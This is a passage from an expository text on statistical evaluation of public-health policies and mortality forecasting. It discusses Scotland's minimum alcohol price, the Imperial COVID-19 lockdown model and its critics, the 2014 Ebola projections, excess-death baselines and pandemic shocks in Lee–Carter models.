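A second difficulty is that neighbouring months tend to be high or low together, for instance during a long cold spell. A regression that treats every month as independent gives intervals that are too narrow. In *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021) analysed 190 published series with six methods that handle this dependence differently. Depending on which two methods were compared, 4% to 25% of the results were statistically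 significant under one but not the other.

Many policies do not act in a single step. In 1975 the statisticians George Box and George Tiao proposed intervention analysis, which models the random variation with an ARIMA process and lets the effect build up or fade:

effect(t) = ω × X(t) + δ × effect(t−1)

ω (omega) is the immediate effect, and δ (delta), between 0 and 1, is the share of last month's effect that carries over. For a permanent policy X stays at 1, and the effect approaches ω/(1−δ). For a one-off event, such as a month-long campaign, X is 1 for one month only.

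| Shape of the effect | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate and lasting (ω = −10, δ = 0) | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Gradual (ω = −4, δ = 0.6, X stays at 1) | −4 | −6.4 | −7.8 | −8.7 | −10 |
| Fading (ω = −10, δ = 0.6, X is 1 once) | −10 | −6 | −3.6 | −2.2 | 0 |

An analyst who fitted a simple step to the first four months of the gradual effect would estimate −6.7 and miss a third of the eventual effect. Lopez Bernal and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the expected shape of the effect before they look at the data, and note that researchers often don't. *Evaluating the policy of closing bars and restaurants in Cataluña* cites a study that used Box and Tiao's method to examine seat-belt laws in eight American states.

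Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015), in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, call interrupted time series analysis arguably the "next best" choice when a randomised trial is impossible. The estimate can be read as the policy's effect only if the earlier trend would have continued without the policy and nothing else affecting the outcome changed at the same date. The agency must also have kept counting the same way, and people must not have reacted early, as shoppers do when they stock up before a price rise. A control series from a place without the policy adjusts only for events that affected both places.

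### Minimum alcohol prices in Scotland

On 1 May 2018 Scotland made it illegal to sell alcohol for less than 50 pence per unit (10 ml of pure alcohol). *Evaluation of Minimum Unit Pricing of Alcohol* cites an estimate that the law affected 47% of the alcohol sold in shops. England had no such law, so it was a natural comparison.

In *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations*, Wyper, Mackay and colleagues (2023) modelled the logarithm of Scotland's monthly death rate from causes wholly attributable to alcohol, from January 2012 to December 2020. Their seasonal ARIMA model included a step in May 2018, when the law took effect, along with the English rate and an index of COVID-19 restrictions. They estimated that deaths were 13.4% lower than they would have been without the law (95% interval 8.3% to 18.4%), or 156 fewer a year. They estimated that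 hospital admissions were 4.1% lower, with an interval that just included zero.

The rate of alcohol deaths nevertheless rose in both countries from late 2019, and by the end of 2020 it was at its highest since the study's data began. The 13.4% is relative to an estimated baseline that also rose, so the increase in Scotland does not by itself show that the law failed.

One objection is that the effect looks too large, since an earlier evaluation found that the law reduced alcohol sales by only 3%. Wyper and colleagues reply that the households that already bought the most cut their purchases most, and that the risk of death rises steeply with consumption, so a small fall in total sales can include a large fall among those most likely to die. The results by deprivation fit this explanation. Deaths fell by 17% to 34% in each of the four most deprived tenths of the population, while the estimates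 for the other six were smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The timing is another reason for doubt, because liver disease develops over years, yet deaths from it fell within 32 months. That is possible if the law mainly helped people who were already seriously ill by leading them to drink less. Deaths from acute causes, such as alcohol poisoning, might be expected to respond sooner, but the estimated effect on them was a 6.6% rise, with an interval from a 14% fall to a 32% rise. These deaths are only about 5% of the total, so the estimate is weak evidence either way.

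Wyper and colleagues ran several checks that they had specified in advance. The estimated fall was 13.1% without the pandemic months, 13.8% with England's two northern regions as the control instead of all of England, and 13.3% with Scottish deaths from an unrelated group of diseases as the control. These similar results are reassuring about the choice of control, but they also suggest that the estimate depends mostly on the dip in Scotland's own series after the law began. An unrelated Scottish event in 2018 could have caused such a dip.

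They also repeated the analysis as if the law had started six months early, and the estimated effect shrank to 2.1%, with an interval that included zero. How reassuring this is depends on whether the test kept the data from after May 2018. If it did, a lasting fall should have shown up almost in full, since most of the months after the false date were also after the real one. The Scottish Government paid for the study but had no role in the analysis. The evidence for a reduction is good, but its size is less certain than the main estimate's interval implies, because that interval is calculated as if the model were correct.

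Later figures are consistent with a continuing benefit from Scotland's price floor, but they do not prove it. Scotland registered 1,152 alcohol-specific deaths in 2025, according to National Records of Scotland's *Alcohol-specific deaths fall 3%* (2026), about 13% more than the 1,020 in 2019. England recorded 7,776, 29% more than in 2019, according to the campaigning Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Alcohol-specific deaths rise in England in 2025* (2026). The price floor was already in force in 2019, so this comparison cannot show its initial effect.

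Scotland raised the minimum price to 65 pence in September 2024. Scottish Health Action on Alcohol Problems (2026), another campaign group, took the fall in deaths in 2025 as a sign that "the right policies can make a difference". There were 33 fewer deaths than in 2024, but two such yearly counts typically differ by almost 50 through chance alone.

### When several measures arrive together

The Scottish law took effect on its own date, whereas in March 2020 European governments closed schools, banned events, told people to keep their distance and ordered lockdowns within a few weeks, sometimes on the same day. Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London (2020, Nature) tried to estimate the effect of each of five such measures in eleven countries.

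They worked backwards from deaths. Bhatt, Ferguson and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian Modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes*, describe the approach, which has two linked equations:

new infections today = R(t) × sum of (past infections × share of transmission at that delay)

expected deaths today = fatality rate × sum of (past infections × share of deaths at that delay)

The reproduction number, R(t), is the average number of people one infected person infects under the conditions of day t. In the model, it changes only when a government introduces a measure. *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2020), a technical update from the Imperial team, states the assumption that transmission responds immediately to a measure instead of falling gradually as behaviour changes.

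*The coronavirus response* recounts two results that became famous, that the measures had together averted 3.1 million deaths (2.8 to 3.5 million) and that lockdown had cut transmission by 81% (75% to 87%). The other measures came too close together in time for their individual effects to be identified. The Belgian state cited the paper in court to defend its policy.

Separating the effects of measures introduced close together is hard. Suppose R falls from 3.5 to 0.7 during a fortnight with three new measures. The data show only that together they multiplied transmission by 0.2. An events ban that halved transmission, school closures that cut it by a fifth and a lockdown that halved it again would give 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. Two measures that each cut it by 5% and a lockdown that cut it by 78% would also give about 0.2. Using deaths makes it harder still to date changes in transmission,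 because the delay from infection to death varies widely. A later analysis used a median delay of 23 days, with 95% of delays between 9 and 59 days.

The problem was visible in Sweden, where deaths declined without a lockdown. The Imperial model gave an extra, country-specific effect to whichever measure came last in each country. Critics reran the code and reported in Nature later that year that the model estimated that the ban on public events cut transmission by 71% in Sweden, but by less than 2% on average in the other ten countries. Without the extra term, the model did not reproduce the fall in Swedish deaths. When the critics changed which Swedish measure counted as last, most of the effect moved to that measure. A small change of definition could change which measure came last, such as dating the ban from the limit of 500 people on 12 March or the limit of 50 on 29 March. The critics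 did not dispute that the measures as a whole had slowed the virus.

Another group applied a second Imperial model, written for American states, to the European data. In that model lockdown had little or no effect, because transmission had usually fallen a long way by the time lockdown began.

In their reply, Flaxman and colleagues defended partial pooling, which assumes that a measure has a similar but not identical effect in each country. *Epidemia* (2021), which documents the team's software based on the model, repeats the argument that if every country had to share exactly the same effects, an outlier such as Sweden would distort the estimates for all of them. That is a fair reason for letting countries differ, but it does not explain why an events ban should work so much better in Sweden. *Epidemia* calls the large Swedish effect "most probably an artifact". It also reports that, with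 the more exact fitting method, the intervals for every measure except lockdown included zero.

Bhatt and colleagues wrote that the later course of the epidemic had confirmed the estimates. Flaxman similarly said, in a January 2021 comment quoted in *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021), that the effects of second and third lockdowns, such as Ireland's, were visible "with the naked eye". Later lockdowns provide better evidence because they came at more varied times, but they cannot show how much of the fall in March 2020 came from lockdown and how much from the measures a few days earlier.

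Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) argue in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* that a rise in infections before a lockdown and a fall after it do not show that the lockdown caused the fall. Governments order lockdowns only while cases or deaths are still rising, and every wave ends eventually, so the pattern would appear whatever the lockdown did. They reconstructed daily infections from deaths in ten countries without tying changes in transmission to policy dates. Only the first Belgian and second Italian lockdowns coincided with the peak in infections. Elsewhere infections had peaked before the lockdown or began to fall without a full one, although lockdowns probably made waves subside faster.

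For England, two sets of survey data support an early peak, but the reconstruction also relies on assumptions. In *Discussion of 'Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response'* (2025), Jason Wyse and colleagues asked whether its smooth curves might blur an abrupt change, and another contributor argued that daily deaths alone cannot support such a strong conclusion. Wood and colleagues had tested for this blurring and found the timing robust.

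Other studies have not settled the matter. *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026* cites one that estimates that limits on gatherings cut transmission by 42% and stay-at-home orders cut it by a further 13%, and another that estimates that lockdowns reduced deaths by 2% to 3%. The estimate of 3.1 million averted deaths depends on an equally uncertain baseline, which assumes that people would not have changed their behavior without government orders.

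### How a planned policy enters a projection

A policy that has not started has left no mark on the series, so its effect has to come from somewhere else. The planner needs an effect size, usually from another country, a trial or a simulation, as well as a start date and a phase-in, the speed at which the policy reaches its full effect. The simplest version is

projected deaths = baseline × (1 − effect × share of the policy in force)

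Suppose a country has 1,200 alcohol deaths in 2027, rising by 2% a year, and plans a minimum alcohol price that will eventually cut deaths by 12%. The policy has a quarter of its full effect in 2028, half in 2029 and all of it in 2030.

| Year | Baseline | Share in force | Projected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1,200 | 0% | 1,200 |
| 2028 | 1,224 | 25% | 1,187 |
| 2029 | 1,248 | 50% | 1,174 |
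| 2030 | 1,273 | 100% | 1,121 |

If the policy's effect is between 8% and 18%, the figure for 2030 is between 1,044 and 1,172. If the effect is exactly 12% but baseline growth could be anywhere from 0% to 4% a year, the figure is between 1,056 and 1,188. The trend forecast contributes about as much uncertainty as the policy does here, so a range that reflects only uncertainty about the effect is too narrow.

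An effect estimated in one country may not apply in another. Scotland had cheap alcohol and a death rate from alcohol about twice England's, and a country where few drinks cost less than the minimum price would gain little from the policy. The policy may also change the behaviour on which the estimate depends, as Lucas warned. A planner can also count the policy twice. If a programme began two years ago and the planner extends the recent trend, the trend already contains part of the effect, so subtracting the full effect makes the projection too low.

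Holmes, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Public health impacts of increasing the minimum unit price for alcohol*, modelled Scotland's move to a minimum of 65 pence by simulating drinkers. Their model divides the adult population into 800 groups that buy ten types of drink, and calculates how each group's purchases and health respond to prices. The model can represent a price that has never applied before, but its accuracy depends on how well the modellers know those responses. They also point out that a minimum price has to rise with inflation to stay effective, so the projected effect of a fixed price should fade over time.

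Publishing a projection can also change the outcome. If a ministry publishes an alarming figure and the public takes precautions in response, the figure will turn out too high, partly because it was published. A reassuring projection can turn out too low if it persuades people to drop their precautions, and a warning of a drug shortage can cause or worsen the shortage if patients hoard the drug. The outcome alone therefore cannot show whether a projection that turned out too high was badly calculated or a useful warning. Bhatt and colleagues recommend reading epidemic forecasts as scenarios because policy adapts so quickly.

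### Ebola in 2014

The best-known example is a projection of the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014), a CDC report published on 26 September 2014, projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed, or 1.4 million after correcting for under-reporting. The higher figure was more than one in eight people in the two countries. The whole epidemic, which included Guinea and continued well beyond January, ended with about 28,600 reported cases.

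The model was a spreadsheet that moved patients through incubation, illness and recovery or death. An ill person at home without isolation infected 0.3 people a day for six days, or 1.8 in all. A patient in a treatment unit infected 0.12 people in all, and one isolated less strictly at home or in the community infected 0.18. With 18% of Liberian patients in treatment units or isolation, each patient infected about 1.5 people on average, and the epidemic grew. With 70%, the average would be about 0.65, and the epidemic would die out. The report's main recommendation, to isolate 70% of patients, came from this calculation.

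To correct for under-reporting, Meltzer and colleagues compared the number of hospital beds their model predicted would be in use on 28 August with experts' estimates of the true number, which were 2.5 times higher. They multiplied every case count by 2.5, which in effect assumes that 40% of cases were reported throughout. They then checked the model against the next two weeks of reported cases. Its predictions were 8.8% too high in Liberia and 7.6% too low in Sierra Leone.

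Small errors in a growth rate produce large errors in long projections. A rise from 21,000 cases at the end of September to 1.4 million on 20 January implies that cases double about every 18.5 days. Had they doubled every 25 days instead, the January total would have been about 470,000. The report suggested that limiting projections to about three months might be more appropriate, but its January figure was nearly five months beyond the data.

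CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) defends the earlier estimates as showing what could happen if nobody acted, and explains that treatment units, home care kits and changes in behaviour had since slowed the epidemic. The original report had stated that its higher figures would become very unlikely once the planned help arrived. Meltzer and colleagues never offered 1.4 million as a forecast, though it would have been far too high as one.

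That defence explains only part of what happened. According to CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015), Liberia had 8,012 reported cases by 27 December, compared with about 226,000 projected without action. But weekly cases there had peaked in mid-September, before the projection was published and soon after foreign governments had promised help. The projection therefore cannot have caused the decline, and foreign beds can have contributed little to it. Liberians were probably already changing how they nursed the sick and buried the dead. The model held this behaviour constant for five months, so it was too pessimistic even for a scenario without outside help.

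The projection's error for Sierra Leone is harder to excuse. The country had 9,409 reported cases by 27 December, 24% more than the roughly 7,600 projected, even though the response there had grown. A projection that assumes no further action should be too high if people act and the actions help. Instead, growth must have sped up after August, so the condition "if current trends continue" did not hold.

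The projection was still useful for the decision at hand. In one set of scenarios, each 30-day delay in expanding treatment units roughly tripled the daily number of cases at the peak. That comparison depends much less on the exact growth rate than the January total does. *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia* describes a model that let hospital admissions and safe burials change over time, which makes it a better starting point for a forecast.

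### Scoring a scenario that came true

Sometimes a projection's condition holds, and the projection can then be tested. Early in 2020, another Imperial model projected about 35,000 deaths in Sweden's first wave if the whole population kept its distance without a full lockdown, which is close to what Sweden did. Fewer than 6,000 people died, according to Wood and colleagues.

A second case dates from December 2021, when the Omicron variant reached England. Modellers advising the British government projected hospital occupancy without a new lockdown, and their advice pointed strongly towards imposing one. The government did not do so, and occupancy stayed below the scenarios behind the advice. The University of Warwick team had published a milder scenario, in which Omicron was a tenth as severe as the previous variant. The bottom of its range included the outcome, but the official advice did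 not present that scenario as credible. People may have been more cautious than the models assumed, but the scenarios probably also overstated Omicron's severity, an error unrelated to lockdown.

Both examples involve a single condition that happened to hold. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub had a harder problem because it projected several possible futures at a time, and none of them came true exactly. *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, describes how the hub began in December 2020, when the first vaccines arrived. Organisers define scenarios, normally by combining two uncertain factors such as vaccination rates and a new variant. Several research teams then run their own models on every scenario, projecting 3 to 24 months ahead, and the hub combines the results. In eleven of the first sixteen rounds, the scenarios differed in their assumptions about vaccination.

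A projection can be wrong because of its scenario or its model, and evaluators have to separate the two errors. Suppose a model projects 10,000 hospital admissions if 60% of people take a booster and 6,000 if 80% do. Then 70% take it and 8,500 people are admitted. Interpolating between the scenarios gives 8,000 admissions, so the model's own error is 500. If instead a new variant arrives and 20,000 people are admitted, most of the error comes from the scenarios, because neither included the variant. Evaluators must choose the relevant scenario by comparing its assumptions with events. Choosing the one with the closest projected admissions would reward luck, because with enough scenarios one is nearly always close.

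Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, examined nearly 1.8 million state and national projections in this way. The scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average before an unexpected variant invalidated their assumptions. While the assumptions held, the hub's prediction intervals contained the outcome about as often as intended, and the combined projection was more reliable than any single model's.

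The method used to combine the models affected the projected range. If one model gives a range of 5,000 to 7,000 admissions and another 11,000 to 13,000, averaging the ends of the ranges gives 8,000 to 10,000, which is unlikely under both models. The hub's ensemble instead averages the models' probabilities, which here gives a range of about 5,000 to 13,000 and so keeps the disagreement between the models as part of the uncertainty.

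A health ministry most wants to know how many admissions a booster campaign would prevent. That number is the difference between admissions with the campaign and admissions without it, and at most one of these scenarios can occur. A model could therefore score well on its projections of the actual future and still be wrong about the campaign's effect. The evidence for that effect has to come from trials and controlled studies of earlier campaigns.

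### Deaths from the 2025 aid cuts

Projections of deaths from cuts in foreign aid are now the largest test of these methods. In early 2025 the US government froze foreign aid and then cancelled most programmes of its development agency, USAID. Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025, The Lancet) projected about 14 million additional deaths by 2030, with a range of roughly 8.5 to 19.7 million, including about 4.5 million deaths of children under five.

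The effect size came from data on 133 countries between 2001 and 2021. In a regression, high USAID funding was associated with 15% lower mortality at all ages and 32% lower mortality among young children. The projection assumes that withdrawing the money reverses the benefit. But donors did not choose countries at random, and some countries that received a lot of aid may have improved for other reasons, such as cheaper HIV drugs. Mortality may also rise more slowly or more quickly than it fell. Trained nurses keep their skills after a grant ends, but patients who lose their HIV drugs can fall ill within months. Other donors and national governments may replace part of the money.

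The WHO's estimate of worldwide tuberculosis incidence still fell slightly in 2025, so the first observed figures do not show a sudden reversal. This is a weak test, because countries that pay for most of their own tuberculosis control, such as India and China, account for a large share of cases. People who go untreated also infect others over months or years, so any resulting rise in cases would be gradual, and a programme that has lost its staff finds fewer cases.

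The most widely noticed figure for child deaths is itself a projection. In December 2025 the Gates Foundation published IHME estimates that deaths under five would rise from 4.6 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025, after decades of decline. IHME's models assume that less money means more deaths, so these estimates could not independently confirm those of Cavalcanti and colleagues, even if the two agreed. The rise of 200,000 is also well below the average of 750,000 extra deaths a year in the Cavalcanti projection (4.5 million over about six years), though the effect would probably build up gradually.

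Counting the deaths will be difficult. Fourteen million over about six years is roughly 2.3 million a year, or 4% of all deaths worldwide, and many of the countries most affected do not register most deaths. These countries estimate child mortality from household surveys, and the cuts ended American funding for the largest programme of such surveys, the Demographic and Health Surveys. Where no new survey takes place, statisticians extend earlier trends, and the resulting figures cannot show whether the trend has broken.

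The best evidence may come from countries that register most deaths and relied on American money to different degrees. South Africa is one candidate because it registers most adult deaths and lost support for HIV programmes on a known date. An interrupted time series there, with districts that received little American money as controls, would measure the effect of the cuts directly instead of inferring it from data on two decades of aid.

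## One-off shocks: the pandemic years in mortality series

COVID-19 raised deaths in most countries in 2020 or 2021. To measure its toll, forecasters have to estimate how many people would have died without it. They also have to decide how to treat 2020, 2021 and 2022, which resemble no other recent years, when they forecast mortality for 2030 or 2050. Both tasks start from the figures up to 2019, and small choices about those figures can change the results a great deal.

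### Excess deaths

The usual measure of the toll is

excess deaths = recorded deaths − deaths expected without the pandemic

Excess mortality is the number of observed deaths minus the number expected without the pandemic, which has to be estimated. Its advantage is that it does not depend on who was tested or what a doctor wrote on the death certificate. It includes people who died because hospitals were full, and it subtracts deaths that the pandemic prevented, for example from influenza or traffic accidents. It can therefore be negative, as it was in Australia, Japan and New Zealand.

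*Estimating Global and Country-Specific Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Knutson, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues, 2022) describes how the WHO estimated excess deaths. It puts the worldwide total for 2020 and 2021 at 14.9 million (95% interval 13.3 to 16.6 million), 2.75 times the number of COVID-19 deaths that countries reported. Around a third of the total comes from a statistical model, because 84 of the 194 countries had no usable death counts for those years. A later WHO estimate for 2020 to 2023 is 22.1 million, according to the health magazine POZ.

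Missing data are the main difficulty in poor countries. In rich countries, the recorded total is hardly in doubt, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the baseline.

### One country, three baselines

Germany's Federal Statistical Office recorded 925,200 deaths in 2015, 910,900 in 2016, 932,300 in 2017, 954,900 in 2018, 939,500 in 2019, 985,600 in 2020 and 1,023,700 in 2021. The table extends the 2015–2019 figures in three ways.

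| Baseline, fitted to 2015–2019 | Expected deaths, 2020 | Expected deaths, 2021 | Excess deaths, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year average | 932,600 | 932,600 | 144,000 |
| Straight line | 954,300 | 961,600 | 93,000 |
| Quadratic curve | 953,900 | 960,700 | 95,000 |

The average of past years gives an excess more than 50% higher than the other two baselines. German deaths were rising by about 7,300 a year as the population aged, and the average ignores that trend. *Financial Times* journalists used this baseline to track the pandemic. It is easy to explain, but it overstates the excess where deaths were already rising and understates it where they were falling.

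The curve and the line agree because the five German figures happen to fall almost on a straight line. A small change in those figures can make the two diverge widely, which is what went wrong in the WHO's first estimate for Germany.

### The WHO's estimate for Germany

Using its default method, the WHO estimated 195,000 excess deaths in Germany over 2020 and 2021, with a lower limit of 161,000. Knutson and colleagues found that this estimate was too high and traced the error to two steps that were each defensible.

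Before estimating a baseline, the WHO checks whether a country's death registration looks complete, and scales up the counts if it does not. For Germany it had scaled up 2016, 2017 and 2018 but not 2019, so the adjusted series appeared to dip in the last year before the pandemic. The WHO then fitted a spline, a flexible curve made of short pieces that join smoothly, which followed the dip and continued downward into 2020 and 2021, although the true trend was upward. This made the estimate of expected deaths too low, and therefore the estimate of excess deaths too high.

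The annual figures above show how much this combination can change the estimate. Suppose an analyst raises the counts for 2016 to 2018 by a hypothetical 2% and leaves 2015 and 2019 alone. The quadratic curve then projects 928,000 deaths in 2020 and 898,000 in 2021, and the excess over the two years rises from 95,000 to 184,000. With the straight line, the excess falls from 93,000 to 70,000.

For the corrected estimate, the WHO's statisticians went back to the unadjusted counts and replaced the spline for the yearly trend with a straight line. The estimated excess fell to 122,000 deaths, with an interval of 101,000 to 143,000. The original interval began at 161,000, so the two do not overlap. Like most such intervals, neither accounts for the possibility that the model or the counts are wrong.

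Knutson and colleagues report that the spline and the line give similar results on the unadjusted German counts. The scaling was therefore the immediate cause of the error, and the spline magnified a modest data problem. They made the same two changes for Sweden, where the estimate stayed at about 13,400. The spline remained the default for most other countries, but they acknowledged that it can be sensitive to the last year before the pandemic and made a systematic comparison of baseline models a priority.

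The corrected figure is still 29,000 higher than the straight-line figure in the table, although both use a linear trend. The WHO fitted monthly counts with a seasonal pattern, and modelling details like this, or the version of the counts used, probably also affect the result.

### How far apart the methods are

Germany was not the only case. *Estimating excess mortality in high-income countries during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023) compares six sets of estimates for the same two years. The table shows some of them in excess deaths per million people per year.

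| Country | De Nicola | Levitt | World Mortality Dataset | The Economist | WHO | IHME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | −411 | −278 | 102 | 185 | −9 | 69 |
| Denmark | −305 | −271 | 78 | 210 | 319 | 892 |
| Germany | 25 | 329 | 532 | 681 | 736 | 1,221 |
| Italy | 815 | 973 | 1,412 | 1,606 | 1,353 | 2,179 |
| Lithuania | 1,431 | 2,019 | 2,864 | 3,112 | 3,087 | 3,578 |

Estimates of Germany's excess deaths over the two years range from 4,000 to 203,000, in a population of about 83 million. For Denmark and Norway, some methods show excess deaths and others show none. Denmark did far worse than Norway by IHME's estimates, but slightly better by those of the World Mortality Dataset, which uses a linear trend. Under all six methods, Lithuania did worse than Italy and Italy did worse than Germany, so large differences between countries hold across methods, but rankings of similar countries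 often change.

Estimates of excess mortality disagree partly because they treat age differently. De Nicola, Kauermann and Höhle (2021), in *On assessing excess mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic*, calculate expected deaths separately for each age group and add them up. When the number of people over 80 is growing quickly, as it was in Germany, this method gives more expected deaths, and so a smaller excess, than extending the trend in past totals. It still requires an assumption about the death rate at each age. If those rates would have kept falling without the pandemic, holding them at their earlier level makes expected deaths too high and the excess too low. In Germany, a 1% error in expected deaths changes the excess by about 9,500 deaths a year.

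Nepomuceno, Klimkin and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Excess Mortality due to the COVID‐19 Pandemic*, tested such choices in 26 countries. They varied the mortality index (two versions), the number of past years in the baseline (three), the method of estimating the baseline (four) and the time unit of the data (two), giving up to 48 combinations per country. The choices of index and method produced the largest differences. These differences varied in size between countries, so the ranking of countries also changed.

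Other comparisons show the same sensitivity. For Spain, *The Economist* published two estimates of about 86,300 and 89,600 excess deaths, the *Financial Times* had 81,300, and *Lessons learned and lessons missed*, a study of 40 industrialised countries and US states, had 76,100. The study's interval contained the other figures. *Assessing COVID-19-Related Excess Mortality Using Multiple Approaches*, a paper on Italy, gives a range from several models rather than a single estimate. A range is more honest for a figure that depends on an unobservable baseline, provided that the models are all reasonable. Including the default German estimate would have widened such a range without improving it.

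### What to do with the pandemic years in a forecast

A baseline for 2020 excludes the pandemic years by design, but anyone making a forecast today must decide how to treat them. Forecasters can keep these years as ordinary data, give them less weight, drop them, or model them as a shock that ends, fades or lasts.

A simplified version of the Lee–Carter model, in which a single yearly index k drives death rates at all ages, shows the effect of each choice. Suppose a one-unit rise in k raises the death rate at every age by 1%. The index falls by 1 a year, from 0 in 2009 to −10 in 2019. The pandemic then lifts it above this trend by 12 in 2020, 6 in 2021 and 3 in 2022, so the recorded values are +1, −6 and −10. In a rich country, lowering death rates by 1% at all ages adds very roughly 0.1 years to life expectancy. A forecaster at the end of 2022 gets the following results.

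| Treatment of 2020–2022 | Index, 2025 | Index, 2032 | Life expectancy in 2032, compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep as ordinary years | −12.3 | −17.7 | 0.5 years lower |
| Half weight | −14.2 | −20.3 | 0.3 years lower |
| Lasting level shift | −13.0 | −20.0 | 0.3 years lower |
| Pulse that halves each year | −15.6 | −23.0 | Same |
| Drop the years, or a pulse that has ended | −16.0 | −23.0 | Same |

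Keeping the pandemic years as ordinary data distorts the forecast most. The random walk with drift starts from the raised value for 2022 and, because the drift depends only on the first and last years, also estimates a slower yearly decline, 0.77 instead of 1. The forecast therefore moves further from the old path each year. The prediction interval also becomes implausibly wide. The yearly changes of +11, −7 and −4 raise the standard deviation of the shocks to about 4, so the 95% range ten years ahead is about ±25, or two and a half years of life expectancy in either direction. A random walk treats every shock as permanent, although most of this one had already reversed.

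Half weight means replacing the 2022 value with the midpoint between the recorded figure and the old path. *Assessing the impact of the COVID-19 shock* (2021) shows how to weight the 2020 figures either when estimating the model or when projecting from it. The more weight these figures get, the more they affect projected life expectancy. Actuaries can easily adjust the weight, but the 2020 data don't show what it should be.

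Dropping the pandemic years and modelling them as a finished pulse lead to the same central forecast. A forecaster who drops them implicitly assumes that there will never be another pandemic, whereas one who models them can include the chance of a new one. In the example, the pulse adds up to about 24 percentage points of extra mortality (12 + 6 + 3 and so on). One such pandemic every fifty years would raise average death rates by about 0.5% and lower average life expectancy by about 0.05 years. This has a negligible effect on the central forecast, but an insurer that has to stay solvent in the bad years needs the forecast range to include such pandemics.

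### Shocks in the Lee–Carter model

The example treats all ages alike. In a real Lee–Carter model, a rise in the index k affects each age according to a fixed sensitivity, b(x). Sensitivities tend to be high for children, whose death rates have fallen most over the decades, while COVID-19 killed mainly older people. A model that represents the pandemic as a rise in k therefore gets the age pattern of the deaths wrong. *The long shadow of pandemic* (2026), a paper on the lingering effects of mortality shocks, notes this limitation in some of the earlier models with jumps.

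More recent models give the shock its own age pattern. In simplified form,

ln m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x) × k(t) + c(x) × J(t) + error

J(t) = ρ × J(t−1) + new shock in year t

Here J(t) is the size of the shock in year t, c(x) is its effect at age x, and ρ (rho) is the share of last year's shock that persists. With ρ = 0 the shock is a pulse that disappears after a year, with ρ = 1 it is a lasting level shift, and with ρ = 0.5 it halves each year. Box and Tiao used the same device to let the effect of a policy build up or fade.

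*The long shadow of pandemic* reviews models of each kind. In a 2006 model, the jumps are part of k itself, so the random walk carries them forward permanently. In a later version, the jump is added separately from k and does not persist. Zhou and Li (2022) combine the long-term pattern, the excess mortality from COVID-19 and expert opinion on how likely future pandemics are. Goes and colleagues let the effect fade gradually.

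All of these models need a value for ρ, and a single pandemic provides little evidence about it. At the end of 2020 every value fitted equally well, because there was only one year of pandemic data. Each additional year helps only if the forecaster knows the underlying path of mortality, because a slow fade looks very similar to a quick fade combined with slower underlying improvement.

How much a temporary shock matters depends on whether the forecaster reports period or cohort life expectancy. Period life expectancy is how long people would live on average if they faced a single year's death rates at every age. Cohort life expectancy follows a real group of people and allows for the changes in death rates that the forecaster expects. A child born in the Netherlands in 2020 will not face 2020's death rate for 80-year-olds when they reach that age, so a temporary shock can cut period life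 expectancy sharply but barely change cohort life expectancy.

*Estimating the impact of the COVID-19 pandemic using granular mortality data* (2022) projected Dutch mortality under different COVID-19 scenarios, using a Li–Lee model, a version of Lee–Carter in which a group of countries shares a common trend. If the pandemic was a one-off event, or if its effect faded, projected cohort life expectancy was about the same as before the pandemic. If part of the effect lasted, the loss became constant and the old trend continued at a lower level.

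A pandemic can raise forecasts of life expectancy. Many of its victims were frail and would have died within a few years, so the survivors are healthier on average and deaths may fall below normal for a while. *Bayesian model averaging for mortality forecasting using leave-future-out validation* (2021) tested this on French data for ages 50 to 90, with a scenario in which this compensation effect lowers deaths by 5%. Projected life expectancy over the following decade rose faster than without the pandemic. Because the size of the effect was assumed, the result shows how the models react and is not evidence that French mortality would improve. It also shows why forecasters should be wary of an unusually good year soon after a bad one.

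### What the actuaries and the United Nations chose

Many British pension schemes and insurers use projections from the Continuous Mortality Investigation (CMI), a company owned by the UK's actuarial profession. Its model estimates how fast death rates in England and Wales are improving at each age, then blends that rate into a long-term rate the user chooses, commonly 1.5% a year. From the 2020 version on, the model could give exceptional years little or no weight.

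The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *CMI Model* (2025) explains that the CMI gave up using weights because the smooth curve no longer matched actual mortality, even though the resulting life expectancies were sensible. CMI_2024, published in June 2025, splits mortality into an underlying part and a pandemic "overlay", which starts in 2020 and halves every year, leaving one thirty-second of it by 2025.

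The same overlay shape fitted poorly when the CMI applied it to American men. Excess mortality in the United States was about as high in 2021 as in 2020, but the overlay allowed for only half as much in the second year. The model assigned the rest to underlying mortality, which then appeared to rise in 2021 and fall again. An overlay that stayed level for two years before halving gave a better fit and a more plausible underlying trend. Any lasting effect of the pandemic that the overlay does not cover would also appear as slower underlying improvement.

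Projected cohort life expectancy at 65 rose by about three months for men and two weeks for women when the method changed, according to Actuarial Post's *CMI Model shows rise in cohort life expectancy*. The new method does not account for the whole rise, because the update also added a year of data. Projections rose by another eight weeks for men and six for women in CMI_2025, released in March 2026 with the method unchanged. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *CMI Model shows further rise in cohort life expectancy* (2026) attributes this second rise to low mortality in 2025.

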